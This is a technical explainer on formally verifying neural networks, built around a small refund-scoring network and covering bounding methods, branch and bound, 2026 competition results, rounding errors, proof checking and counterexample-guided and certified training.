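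These results rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network. They don't show that the networks people train are hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim. They also can't be used to predict how long a particular proof will take. The hard cases are useful for testing verifiers, because the correct answers are known from how the problems were constructed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) includes 96 problems of this kind in its benchmark for that reason.

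### Interval bounds

A verifier can often avoid case analysis by computing an upper bound on s instead of its exact maximum. If the bound is below 0, the refund property is proved. The simplest way to get such a bound is to compute lower and upper limits for every value in the network, layer by layer.

For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the upper limits of the terms with positive weights and the lower limits of the terms with negative weights. For a ReLU, the verifier replaces negative limits with 0. In the refund box, this gives:

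| Value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x1 - x2 | 0.8 - 1 = -0.2 | 1 - 0.6 = 0.4 |
| h1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x1 + x2 - 1 | 0.8 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.4 | 1 + 1 - 1 = 1 |
| h2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| s = h1 - h2 + 0.1 | 0 - 1 + 0.1 = -0.9 | 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.1 |

The upper limit of 0.1 doesn't prove the property, because a request that scored 0.1 would be approved. It doesn't refute the property either, because the solver hasn't found a request that would be approved. The solver therefore returns "unknown", even though the true maximum is -0.1.

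The limit is too high because it combines values that can't occur together. h1 reaches 0.4 only for a refund of 1,000 dollars, and h2 falls to 0.4 only for a refund of 800 dollars. When the verifier reduces each unit to a pair of limits, it discards the information that both units depend on the same amount. In a network with many layers, this error can build up until the limits are useless. However, interval bounds take very little computation, and they are sound, meaning the true value never lies outside them.

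### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs for longer. Instead of limiting each unit by two fixed numbers, the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU runs flat from l to 0 and then rises to u. A straight line that connects the two ends is never below the graph:

```
h <= u / (u - l) * (z - l)
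```

The verifier can use α·z as the lower line, with any slope α from 0 to 1. A unit that is always on or always off needs no approximation.

For h1, l is -0.2 and u is 0.4, so the slope of the upper line is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The line is h1 ≤ (2/3)(x1 - x2 + 0.2). The verifier now works backwards from the output, which is the order that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*:

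1. It starts with s = h1 - h2 + 0.1.
2. h1 has a positive weight, so a higher h1 means a higher s, and the verifier replaces h1 with its upper line. h2 is always on, so it replaces h2 with x1 + x2 - 1.
3. After collecting terms, it gets s ≤ 1.233 - (1/3)·x1 - (5/3)·x2.
4. Both weights are negative, so the right-hand side is highest when x1 and x2 are lowest. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6, it is about -0.033.

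The bound of -0.033 is below 0, which proves the property without case analysis. It is still higher than the true maximum of -0.1 because the line gives h1 a value of 0.267 at that corner, where the actual value is 0.2. It is tighter than the interval bound because the formula still contains x1 and x2 when h1 and h2 are combined. A larger amount raises both h1 and h2, and the two effects largely cancel out.

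In a larger network, the verifier repeats this substitution for every layer, from the last to the first. If a unit's weight is negative when the verifier reaches it, the verifier uses the unit's lower line instead. Before it can draw a unit's lines, it also needs l and u for that unit, which it can get by running the whole procedure on the part of the network that leads up to the unit. Li and colleagues compare the running time of one such pass to that of computing a gradient, the central routine calculation in training.

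Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some slopes give much tighter bounds than others, so alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, can search for good ones. The search does not change the refund bound because that bound uses no lower line.

Relaxation can fail to prove a property that is true. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, which represents each value in the network as a sum of shared terms and adds a new term for the approximation error of each undecided unit. Its example is a network much like the refund network, with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two units, one of them undecided. The method bounds the output between 0 and 3, although the true maximum is 2. The network would therefore satisfy a specification requiring the output to stay below 2.5, but this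 calculation couldn't prove it.

The approach works for ReLUs and any other operation that fits between two linear bounds, including sines and the multiplications in the attention layers of language models.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. On a smaller box, fewer units are undecided and the lines fit the remaining ones more closely. This gives a simple algorithm:

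1. Put the whole box on a list of unproved pieces.
2. Take a piece from the list and compute a bound for it.
3. If the bound proves the property for that piece, discard the piece.
4. If it doesn't, look for a counterexample in the piece. If there is none to be found, split the piece in two and put both halves on the list.
5. Continue until the list is empty, which proves the property for the whole box, or until a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

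With splitting, even interval bounds can prove the refund property. Suppose the verifier always halves the longer side of a piece. If the sides are equally long, it halves the amount. It first cuts the box at 80 days. For the older purchases, h1 is at most 0.2 and h2 is at least 0.6, so s is at most -0.3, which proves the property for that half. The other half still has an upper bound of 0.1 on s, so the verifier cuts it at 900 dollars. Both parts have an upper bound of 0, which is too high because a score of 0 means approval. Two more rounds of cuts prove the property for the rest, and the finished proof consists of seven pieces. Linear relaxation needed only one piece, but each of its bounds takes more computation.

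The verifier has to choose which input to split, and a good choice can save a lot of time. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that multiplies the absolute value of each input's weight in the linear bound by the width of that input's range, then splits the input with the largest product. In the refund box, the products are about 0.07 for the amount and 0.67 for the age, so the verifier would split the age first.

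A verifier can also split on a unit instead of an input. Splitting on h1 gives the two cases in the first table and the exact maximum of -0.1. Splitting on units always ends, because the network has finitely many units and only linear programs remain once they are all fixed. Halving the inputs can go on forever, even when the property is true. If the shop wanted proof that the score never exceeds -0.1, interval bounds would give every piece touching the 60-day edge a limit slightly above -0.1, however small the piece, so the verifier would keep halving.

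Reluplex also splits on units. It differs from branch and bound mainly in what it does between splits, which is to run a long sequential search with exact constraints. Branch and bound calculates a bound for each piece instead. Each calculation is short and doesn't depend on the other pieces, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at the same time. Manino and colleagues call branch and bound with adjustable linear bounds the most effective approach at present. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses this approach and came first in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on.

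In practice, a verifier first tries the steps that need the least computation. As Li and colleagues describe it, alpha-beta-CROWN begins by searching for a counterexample. It starts from many inputs in the box and repeatedly adjusts each one to bring it closer to violating the property. If it finds none, it computes one set of linear bounds for the whole box, and it starts splitting only if those bounds don't prove the property.

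### Ten days outside the box

Now suppose the shop decides to send large refunds to a clerk sooner, after 50 days, so the agent has to refuse them from then on. The new box covers the same amounts, but x2 ranges from 0.5 to 1. The network's weights haven't changed.

The linear bound for this box is about 0.157, so it no longer proves the property. The bound is highest at the corner x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.5, so that is an obvious input to try on the real network. There, x1 - x2 and x1 + x2 - 1 are both 0.3, so h1 and h2 cancel and s is 0.1. The agent would approve a refund of 800 dollars on a purchase 50 days old, which is a counterexample to the new rule.

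The problem extends beyond that corner. Both units are on in this part of the box, so the score is 1.1 - 2·x2, which is at least 0 whenever x2 is at most 0.55. The network therefore approves every refund from 800 to 1,000 dollars on purchases 50 to 55 days old. It refuses them from day 56 on. To meet the new rule, the shop will have to retrain the network or stop using it for these requests.

The first certificate is still correct, but it doesn't cover purchases 50 to 59 days old, for which the network refuses some requests and approves others. The score in the first box never rose above -0.1, which might have reassured the shop. But this network's score rises by 0.02 for each day that a purchase is newer, so five days were enough to use up that margin.

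On the other side of the box, where purchases are more than 100 days old, h1 is off and the score is 1.1 - x1 - x2. The score keeps falling as the purchase gets older, so the network still correctly refuses these refunds, but the first certificate didn't establish that either.

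## How large a network can be verified, and how far to trust the verifier

The refund network has two units, and its proof fits on a page. The best evidence of how far the same methods scale comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The organisers, Ladner and colleagues, ran them on rented machines of equal cost.

### The 2026 competition

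Each task in the competition, called an instance, consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups called benchmarks. The time limit was, for example, 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier and about 20 minutes for the largest image network. A tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raised its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right.

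Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 3,164 solved instances, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also an organiser, built it over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679.

Many of the instances are easy. One organiser entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds for the whole region without splitting anything. It solved 1,551 instances, finding 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs.

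The totals also depend on how many instances each benchmark contributes. Nearly a third of the track, 1,080 instances, comes from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights) each. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of these and every instance in 12 other benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it left unsolved, 200 involve image classifiers.

### What makes a network hard to verify

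Results for alpha-beta-CROWN on six benchmarks show how little the number of parameters says about difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | bands of flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | wide ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
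| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | every pixel value, by varying amounts | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | a whole square | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks are a good measure of progress. In 2017, Reluplex ran out of time on four of the 45 networks when it checked the score for "clear of conflict". The 2026 benchmark includes that property for all 45, and three tools solved every instance within the 116-second limit.

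Alpha-beta-CROWN also solved every instance for VGG16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters, but this doesn't show that verifiers can handle 138 million parameters in general. Some of these specifications let only a single pixel change. If no input can change, every unit is decided and one run of the network settles the question, however large the network is. Small changes leave most units decided. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, but the other three took 1,050 to 1,103 seconds each. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which placed third and fourth overall, proved the same 15 and none of the other three.

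The quadrotor controller shows the reverse. It has only 275 parameters, but its specifications cover whole bands of flight states instead of the surroundings of one image. PyRAT, which had coped with most of VGG16, proved none of the 68 true properties here. (It had less than half a minute for each, compared with about 20 minutes for VGG16.)

The number of inputs determines whether a verifier can split the region. With two inputs, cutting each range into a thousand parts gives a million pieces, which a graphics processor can work through quickly. This helps explain why five tools solved all the lattice networks, some of which have 67 million parameters, though many of those are zero. With 3,072 inputs, halving each range once gives 2^3072 pieces, so the verifier has to split on units instead, and the number of undecided units becomes the main obstacle. The Relusplitter benchmark shows this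 by rewriting networks to compute the same function with more undecided units. Alpha-beta-CROWN still solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved only 94.

Architecture also affects how well a network can be verified. Once a verifier has fixed a ReLU as on or off, it can describe the unit exactly with a straight line. A transformer's attention layers multiply computed values together, and splitting tightens the bounds on these products but doesn't make them exact. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, use a simpler substitute for one standard operation, and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The success rate of 61.5 per cent understates what the verifier can do, because the benchmark leaves out images for which simple linear bounds are enough. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers, which turn intermediate values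 into plus or minus one, so a tiny change in the input can make a value jump.

The shop's scoring network could still be verified if it were considerably larger, because it has only two inputs. The language model that reads the customer's message is much harder to verify. Such models have many attention layers and often billions of parameters, and no network in the regular track is close to that size.

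### Wrong answers, and how they come to light

The organisers also counted each tool's incorrect results, together with counterexamples that were missing or failed validation:

| Tool | Solved | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
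| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These numbers combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs, which are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed. An invalid counterexample is harmless because running the network on it exposes the error. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. The sentence classifiers account for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 failures and 54 of nnenum's 58, which suggests that a few faults recurred many times.

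The count of false proofs is also a minimum, because under the competition's rules a reported proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports "unsatisfiable" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but 204 of them counted as correct, and the tool received only two penalties in the whole track.

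ACT's perfect score on the vision transformers is weak evidence that such networks are now easy to verify. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, at roughly one second each, while alpha-beta-CROWN verified 123 with up to 100 seconds for each. ACT may have found a much better method for these networks. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, ACT was penalised on seven of the eight instances that had counterexamples.

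Agreement between tools is a reason to trust a result, but a weaker one if the tools share code. SuperSimple computes its bounds with a library from the alpha-beta-CROWN team, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both tools.

A better test uses problems whose answers the testers already know. *SoundnessBench* trains networks so that a known input violates the specification but the usual search methods fail to find it. A verifier that reports a proof for such a network must contain an error. The benchmark exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which every instance had a counterexample. The 2026 version also included properties that hold, and several tools proved the same 14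 of them.

In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 of the planted counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found 7. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN received its only penalty of the competition here as well, although its own team had proposed the benchmark. No tool settled the instance that drew alpha-beta-CROWN's penalty, so the penalty was probably for an invalid counterexample rather than a false proof.

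A second test uses 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, half of them solvable. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. NeuralSAT was one of them, so a perfect result on one set of known answers doesn't rule out errors on another. The planted counterexamples also become less useful as search methods improve. *SoundnessBench* recommends retraining its networks against each new method, and notes that the networks are fairly small.

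Vibecheck did well on both tests and had no recorded errors anywhere, which is a strong result for a program written largely by a language model. The competition checked its answers, but nobody has proved its code correct, and the same is true of most of its rivals.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a slightly different network from the one that runs. The deployed network calculates with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of binary digits, so it rounds its results.

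The refund network shows the difference. In exact arithmetic, 800 dollars and 55 days give h1 = 0.25 and h2 = 0.35, so the score is 0 and the agent approves. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, with the operations in the order written, the score is about -8 × 10^-17 and the agent refuses. This error favours the shop, but on another input or another computer it could favour the customer, because the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds the numbers.

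The verifier also makes rounding errors. Alpha-beta-CROWN calculates with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, so a bound it reports as slightly below 0 could really be slightly above. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics processor. A simple precaution is for the shop to require every score in the box to be below -0.001 instead of 0, so that rounding errors smaller than 0.001 can't turn a refusal into an approval. But errors can add up in a deep network, and someone has to show that the total stays smaller than this margin.

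Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples near the limit. The organisers run each submitted input, which must now lie exactly within the region, on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used against a tool that reported a proof. Suppose one tool reports a proof that the refund network refuses everything in a box, and another submits a request from that box with a score of -0.00005. Both earn 10 points, even though their answers contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because their reference run is also rounded.

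The difference grows when a company quantizes a network, which means compressing it to save memory by storing the weights as small integers and often rounding the values inside the network as well. If the refund network could only store multiples of 1/16, its constant 0.1 would become 0.125, and that change alone would raise the highest score in the first box from -0.1 to -0.075. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) calculates how far the outputs of the original and compressed networks can differ anywhere in a region. If they differed by at most 0.05 throughout the refund box, the proof for the original would also hold for the compressed network, because none of its scores could rise above -0.05.

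Debbas and colleagues bound the possible outputs of the original and compressed networks separately, then bound the difference between them. On the ACAS Xu networks, their fastest version was about 300 times faster than an earlier method and still gave usable bounds. A slower version narrowed the bounds by 70 to 85 per cent on average for the two smallest regions tested, but the earlier method gave tighter bounds on larger regions. Carrying a proof over to a compressed network is therefore easiest close to a single input and harder across a range as wide as the shop's.

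### Proofs that a simpler program can check

One way to guard against bugs in the verifier would be to verify the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as nearly infeasible for a mature tool, which is a large library that runs on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can output a proof for a separate program, the proof checker, to check. This helps only if the checker is trustworthy and much simpler than the verifier.

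*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such proofs for Marabou. A proof is a tree that records every split. Only linear inequalities remain at the end of each branch, and the proof gives multipliers that combine them into an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution.

For the refund network and its first box, the tree has one split, on h1. The verifier assumes that some request has a score of at least 0:

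- If h1 is on, the assumption means that 1.1 - 2·x2 ≥ 0. The box requires x2 ≥ 0.6. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 1.1 ≥ 1.2, which is false.
- If h1 is off, the assumption means that 1.1 - x1 - x2 ≥ 0. The box requires x1 ≥ 0.8 and x2 ≥ 0.6. Adding all three gives 1.1 ≥ 1.4, which is also false.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole box, that h2 is on throughout, and that the sums are right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers 1 and 2 in the first case, or 1, 1 and 1 in the second. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the sum doesn't produce a contradiction and the checker warns the user.

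The checker's own arithmetic has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point numbers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement with exact arithmetic, written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove their programs correct. Exact arithmetic is slower, so the design offers several modes that give up some reliability for speed. The proof that the checker is correct was still unfinished in that paper, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that the work led to the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

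The main drawback is the size of the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. For the aircraft property that took Reluplex four and a half days, a complete proof would have tens of thousands of branches per network, each with its own multipliers. There is probably no way to keep the proof of every true property short, because that would make the complexity classes NP and co-NP equal.

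Individual proofs can still be made much smaller. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them. The refund network has two variables, and its longer contradiction uses three inequalities. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary parts of a proof while the verifier runs. It made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but added 7 to 20 per cent to verification time.

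VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs, though its organisers call this a long-term goal. Even if it did, a checked proof would usually describe the network in exact arithmetic, so the shop would still need a margin for rounding errors.

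## Training on counterexamples until the proof succeeds

The refund network broke the shop's new rule by approving refunds of 800 to 1,000 dollars on purchases 50 to 55 days old. The shop could retrain it on one of these requests and hope that the others follow, but it would have to run the verifier again to find out. Counterexample-guided training repeats these two steps in a loop:

1. Run the verifier on the whole bounded input domain. If it proves the specification, stop and issue a certificate for the current weights.
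2. If it finds a counterexample, add it to the training data with the correct answer.
3. Train the network on the original data and on every counterexample found so far.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the budget has run out.

If the budget runs out before the proof succeeds, the shop has no certificate, even if the last few rounds found hardly any violations. The loop also stalls if the verifier times out, because a timeout produces neither a proof nor a new example to train on.

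*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) describes the task as an optimisation problem, which is to find the weights with the lowest training loss for which the specification holds at every input in the domain. For the refund network, this means that s < 0 must hold at each of the infinitely many points in the box. A training program can't check infinitely many points one by one, so the loop trains the network to meet the condition at the counterexamples found so far, and the verifier then checks whether it holds throughout the box.

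### Two repairs of the refund network

The network's score is s = h1 - h2 + 0.1. For the counterexample, a refund of 800 dollars after 50 days, h1 and h2 are both 0.3.

The simplest repair is to lower the constant from 0.1 to -0.05. This lowers every score by 0.15, so the highest score in the new box falls from 0.1 to -0.05. When the verifier runs again, its linear bound is about 0.007, slightly too high for a proof, so it splits on h1. The score is at most -0.05 if h1 is on and at most -0.65 if h1 is off, which proves the new rule.

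The network now also refuses a 100-dollar refund after 10 days, which it approved before. Both units are off for this request, so its score is the constant. The verifier doesn't flag this because the specification only covers refunds of 800 dollars or more.

The shop could add the small refund to the training data as a request to approve. But then no constant would work with the present weights on h1 and h2, because both requests have a score equal to the constant, and one score must be below 0 while the other must not. If training could change only the constant, it would go back and forth forever, fixing one request and breaking the other.

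The weight on h2 offers a way out, because h2 is 0.3 for the large refund and 0 for the small one. The shop restores the constant to 0.1 and changes the weight from -1 to -1.5:

```
s = h1 - 1.5·h2 + 0.1
```

The large refund now scores -0.05, and the small one still scores 0.1. The linear bound is again about 0.007, but splitting on h1 again gives a proof, with a maximum of -0.05.

Training on the counterexample alone would probably not find this second repair. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each number in proportion to its influence on the score. At the counterexample, the constant has an influence of 1, and the weights on h1 and h2 only 0.3 each. A single step on these three numbers that lowered the score to -0.05 would reduce the constant by about 0.127 and each weight by about 0.038. The result would pass verification but refuse the 100-dollar refund, which is why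 step 3 includes the original data.

Even the second repair has side effects. Suppose that all amounts up to 1,000 dollars and all ages up to 100 days are equally likely. The new rule requires a different decision for 1 per cent of requests, but changing the constant switches 35.8 per cent from approved to refused, and changing the weight on h2 switches 4.5 per cent. That 4.5 per cent includes a 1,000-dollar refund after 45 days, to which the new rule doesn't apply.

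### Why old certificates expire

Suppose the shop also has a certificate that the original network approves every refund of up to 50 dollars within 14 days. After the change to the constant, the network no longer approves all of these refunds, since a 20-dollar refund after 10 days scores -0.05. After the change to the weight on h2, it still approves them all, but the old certificate doesn't prove this because it applies to a network with a different weight.

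Training the model to follow one rule can make it break another, so the shop has to verify every rule again after each round. Otherwise it could keep relying on an old certificate for a rule that no longer holds. The shop could also put all its rules into one specification, so that the loop stops only when they all hold at once. This takes more computing time per round, and there may be no weights that satisfy all the rules.

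### Why the loop may never end

If the domain is finite and each round of training fixes every counterexample on the list, the loop has to end, because each round permanently rules out at least one input. This guarantee is weak in practice because the loop could take as many rounds as there are inputs. The new refund box still contains about a million requests, counted in whole cents and whole days.

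For continuous inputs, whether the loop ends depends on the model. Boetius and colleagues proved that it ends for linear models and for a single ReLU, if the verifier always returns the worst violation. They showed that it can run forever for ReLU networks if the inputs are unbounded. For ReLU networks on a bounded box, which is the shop's case, they could neither prove nor disprove that it ends.

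The choice of counterexample matters because training on a poor one may change the network very little. Suppose a network approves large refunds up to a cut-off of 55 days, and each round of training moves the cut-off just past the latest counterexample. The verifier first returns a purchase 54 days old, then 53.5, then 53.25, halving the step each time. The cut-off never falls below 53 days, although the rule requires it to be below 50. If the verifier had returned the 50-day purchase first, the network would have met the rule after one round.

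Boetius and colleagues found no sign of this problem in practice. They repaired ACAS Xu networks and a classifier of handwritten digits, once with a verifier that stops at the first counterexample and once with one that looks for the worst. Looking for the worst often took fewer rounds, but each search took longer, and stopping at the first was consistently faster overall. Falsifiers, which look for counterexamples but can't prove that none exist, could also save a good deal of time. The verifier is then needed mainly when the falsifier finds nothing more.

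### Training on points or on whole regions

A counterexample is one point, and a network can learn the right answer there without learning it for the whole region. *Certified training* avoids this by training on the verifier's bounds. Interval bounds are easy to use here because they come from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so training can lower a bound the same way it lowers an error.

In the new refund box, h1 is at most 0.5 and h2 is at least 0.3. The original network therefore has an interval bound of 0.5 - 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.3. If training lowers this bound below 0, the bound itself is the proof, and the verifier doesn't have to split anything. If training changes only the weight on h2, that weight has to fall below -2. The table compares a weight of -2.1 with the two earlier repairs, again treating all amounts up to 1,000 dollars and all ages up to 100 days as equally likely.

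| Change to the network | Highest score in the box | Interval bound | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 69.6% |
| Constant -0.05 | -0.05 | 0.15 | 33.8% |
| Weight on h2 -1.5 | -0.05 | 0.15 | 65.2% |
| Weight on h2 -2.1 | -0.23 | -0.03 | 62.0% |

The last network is the easiest to verify, but it is stricter than necessary. It refuses 1,000-dollar refunds from day 36, two weeks before the rule begins. Its score has to stay far from 0 because interval bounds overestimate the score by 0.2, and training treats this overestimate as a real violation.

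The main alternative is *adversarial training*, which searches for a harmful input near each training example and trains on that input. It resembles the counterexample loop but has no verifier, so it ends without a proof. Whether adversarial training or training on interval bounds makes networks easier to verify seems to depend on the data. *Veriphi* (2026) reports that training on interval bounds led to proofs for 78 per cent of cases on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but for only 1 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Adversarial training reached 58 to 94 per cent on CIFAR-10. *Veriphi* suggests that CIFAR-10's larger number of inputs per picture may be one reason, but its experiments don't separate this from the pictures' greater complexity.

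### The price in accuracy

Researchers usually measure the tradeoff in certified training with two percentages. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines *standard accuracy* as the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly, and *certified accuracy* as the share for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change to the image leads to a wrong answer.

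The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of six networks trained with a combination of attacks and interval bounds. Ladner and colleagues report running alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
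| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | regular | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

When trained for changes of 8/255, which are still hard for a person to see, the regular CIFAR-10 network classifies 57.19 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier can certify 35.49 per cent. Both figures are low for a system that chooses among only ten categories. The regular network trained for changes of 2/255 classifies 83.54 per cent correctly, so the wider guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

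The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 4.99 per cent, but it left more than 14 per cent of images undecided for the wide network at 2/255. That network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the regular network's. If every undecided property were true, however, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the regular one 72.62 per cent, so the benchmark doesn't settle which is more robust. Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since an improvement in a network is of limited use if it can't be proved.

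### Certificates for every state of a machine

The counterexample loop has produced its clearest successes with small networks that control machines. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained networks to identify the states from which a machine can stay safe forever. A state might consist of a robot's position and speed. The network assigns a number to each state, and the states with a number of 0 or less form its safe region. The verifier has to prove two properties:

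- Every state in the region meets the safety limits.
- From every state in the region, the controller's next action leads to another state in the region.

Together, these properties guarantee safety indefinitely, as long as the machine moves as the mathematical model predicts. They have to hold over the whole state space, so this problem is closer to verifying the shop's refund rule than to verifying robustness around a single image.

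A newly trained network usually has many counterexamples, but the verifier returns only one per run. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with a stage that needs less compute, in which they search for counterexamples in large batches and train on them. They start running the verifier once this search finds hardly any. This procedure produced verified networks for all nine control tasks in their benchmark, Cersyve-9, where each state consists of two to six numbers.

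They also describe three obstacles that get worse as the number of state variables grows. Counterexamples become rare and hard to find. Verification becomes slow, and a fairly small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours to verify. The safe region also tends to shrink during training, because a smaller region makes the two properties easier to satisfy. In some experiments it disappeared completely. An empty safe region passes verification trivially, as does an agent that refuses every refund.

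Yang and colleagues counter the shrinkage with an extra term in the training loss. A state that meets the safety limits and leads into the safe region in one step is also safe, so training pushes the network to include it in that region. To speed up verification, they also train the network so that neighbouring states turn on the same units, which leaves fewer linear pieces for the verifier to check.

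*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses the same loop but doesn't require the network to be exact. Training stops once a solver has proved that the network's error stays below a fixed limit for every state and time in the domain. The calculation of which states are safe then accounts for the remaining error. This compromise is sensible because a trained network will rarely satisfy an equation exactly.

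### Patching a controller without retraining it

Retraining can change a network's behaviour far from the counterexample, as the change to the refund constant did. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing individual actions. Its controllers divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each, so a repair can replace the action in one cell without changing the others.

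Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, calculates all the states a system can reach within a given number of steps. If an unsafe state is among them, it looks for a different action just before the failure. If that is too late, for example because a car is already going too fast to stop, it goes back one step at a time until it finds an action that lets the system continue safely. A solver then combines the repairs for all the failures and chooses one action per cell, keeping close to the original controller where it can. Kresse and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the solver and the search, ReachECO always ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown".

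They compared it with the usual loop on a task in which a car must avoid hitting a slower car in front. Some methods were given a description of the states from which a collision is inevitable, and others were not. The times and changes are averages over five trained controllers.

| Method | Knew the inevitable collisions | Certified | Time | Behaviour changed | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
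| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Verify and retrain, cell-based controllers | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Verify and retrain, ReLU controllers | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only repair | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Retraining without a verifier | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

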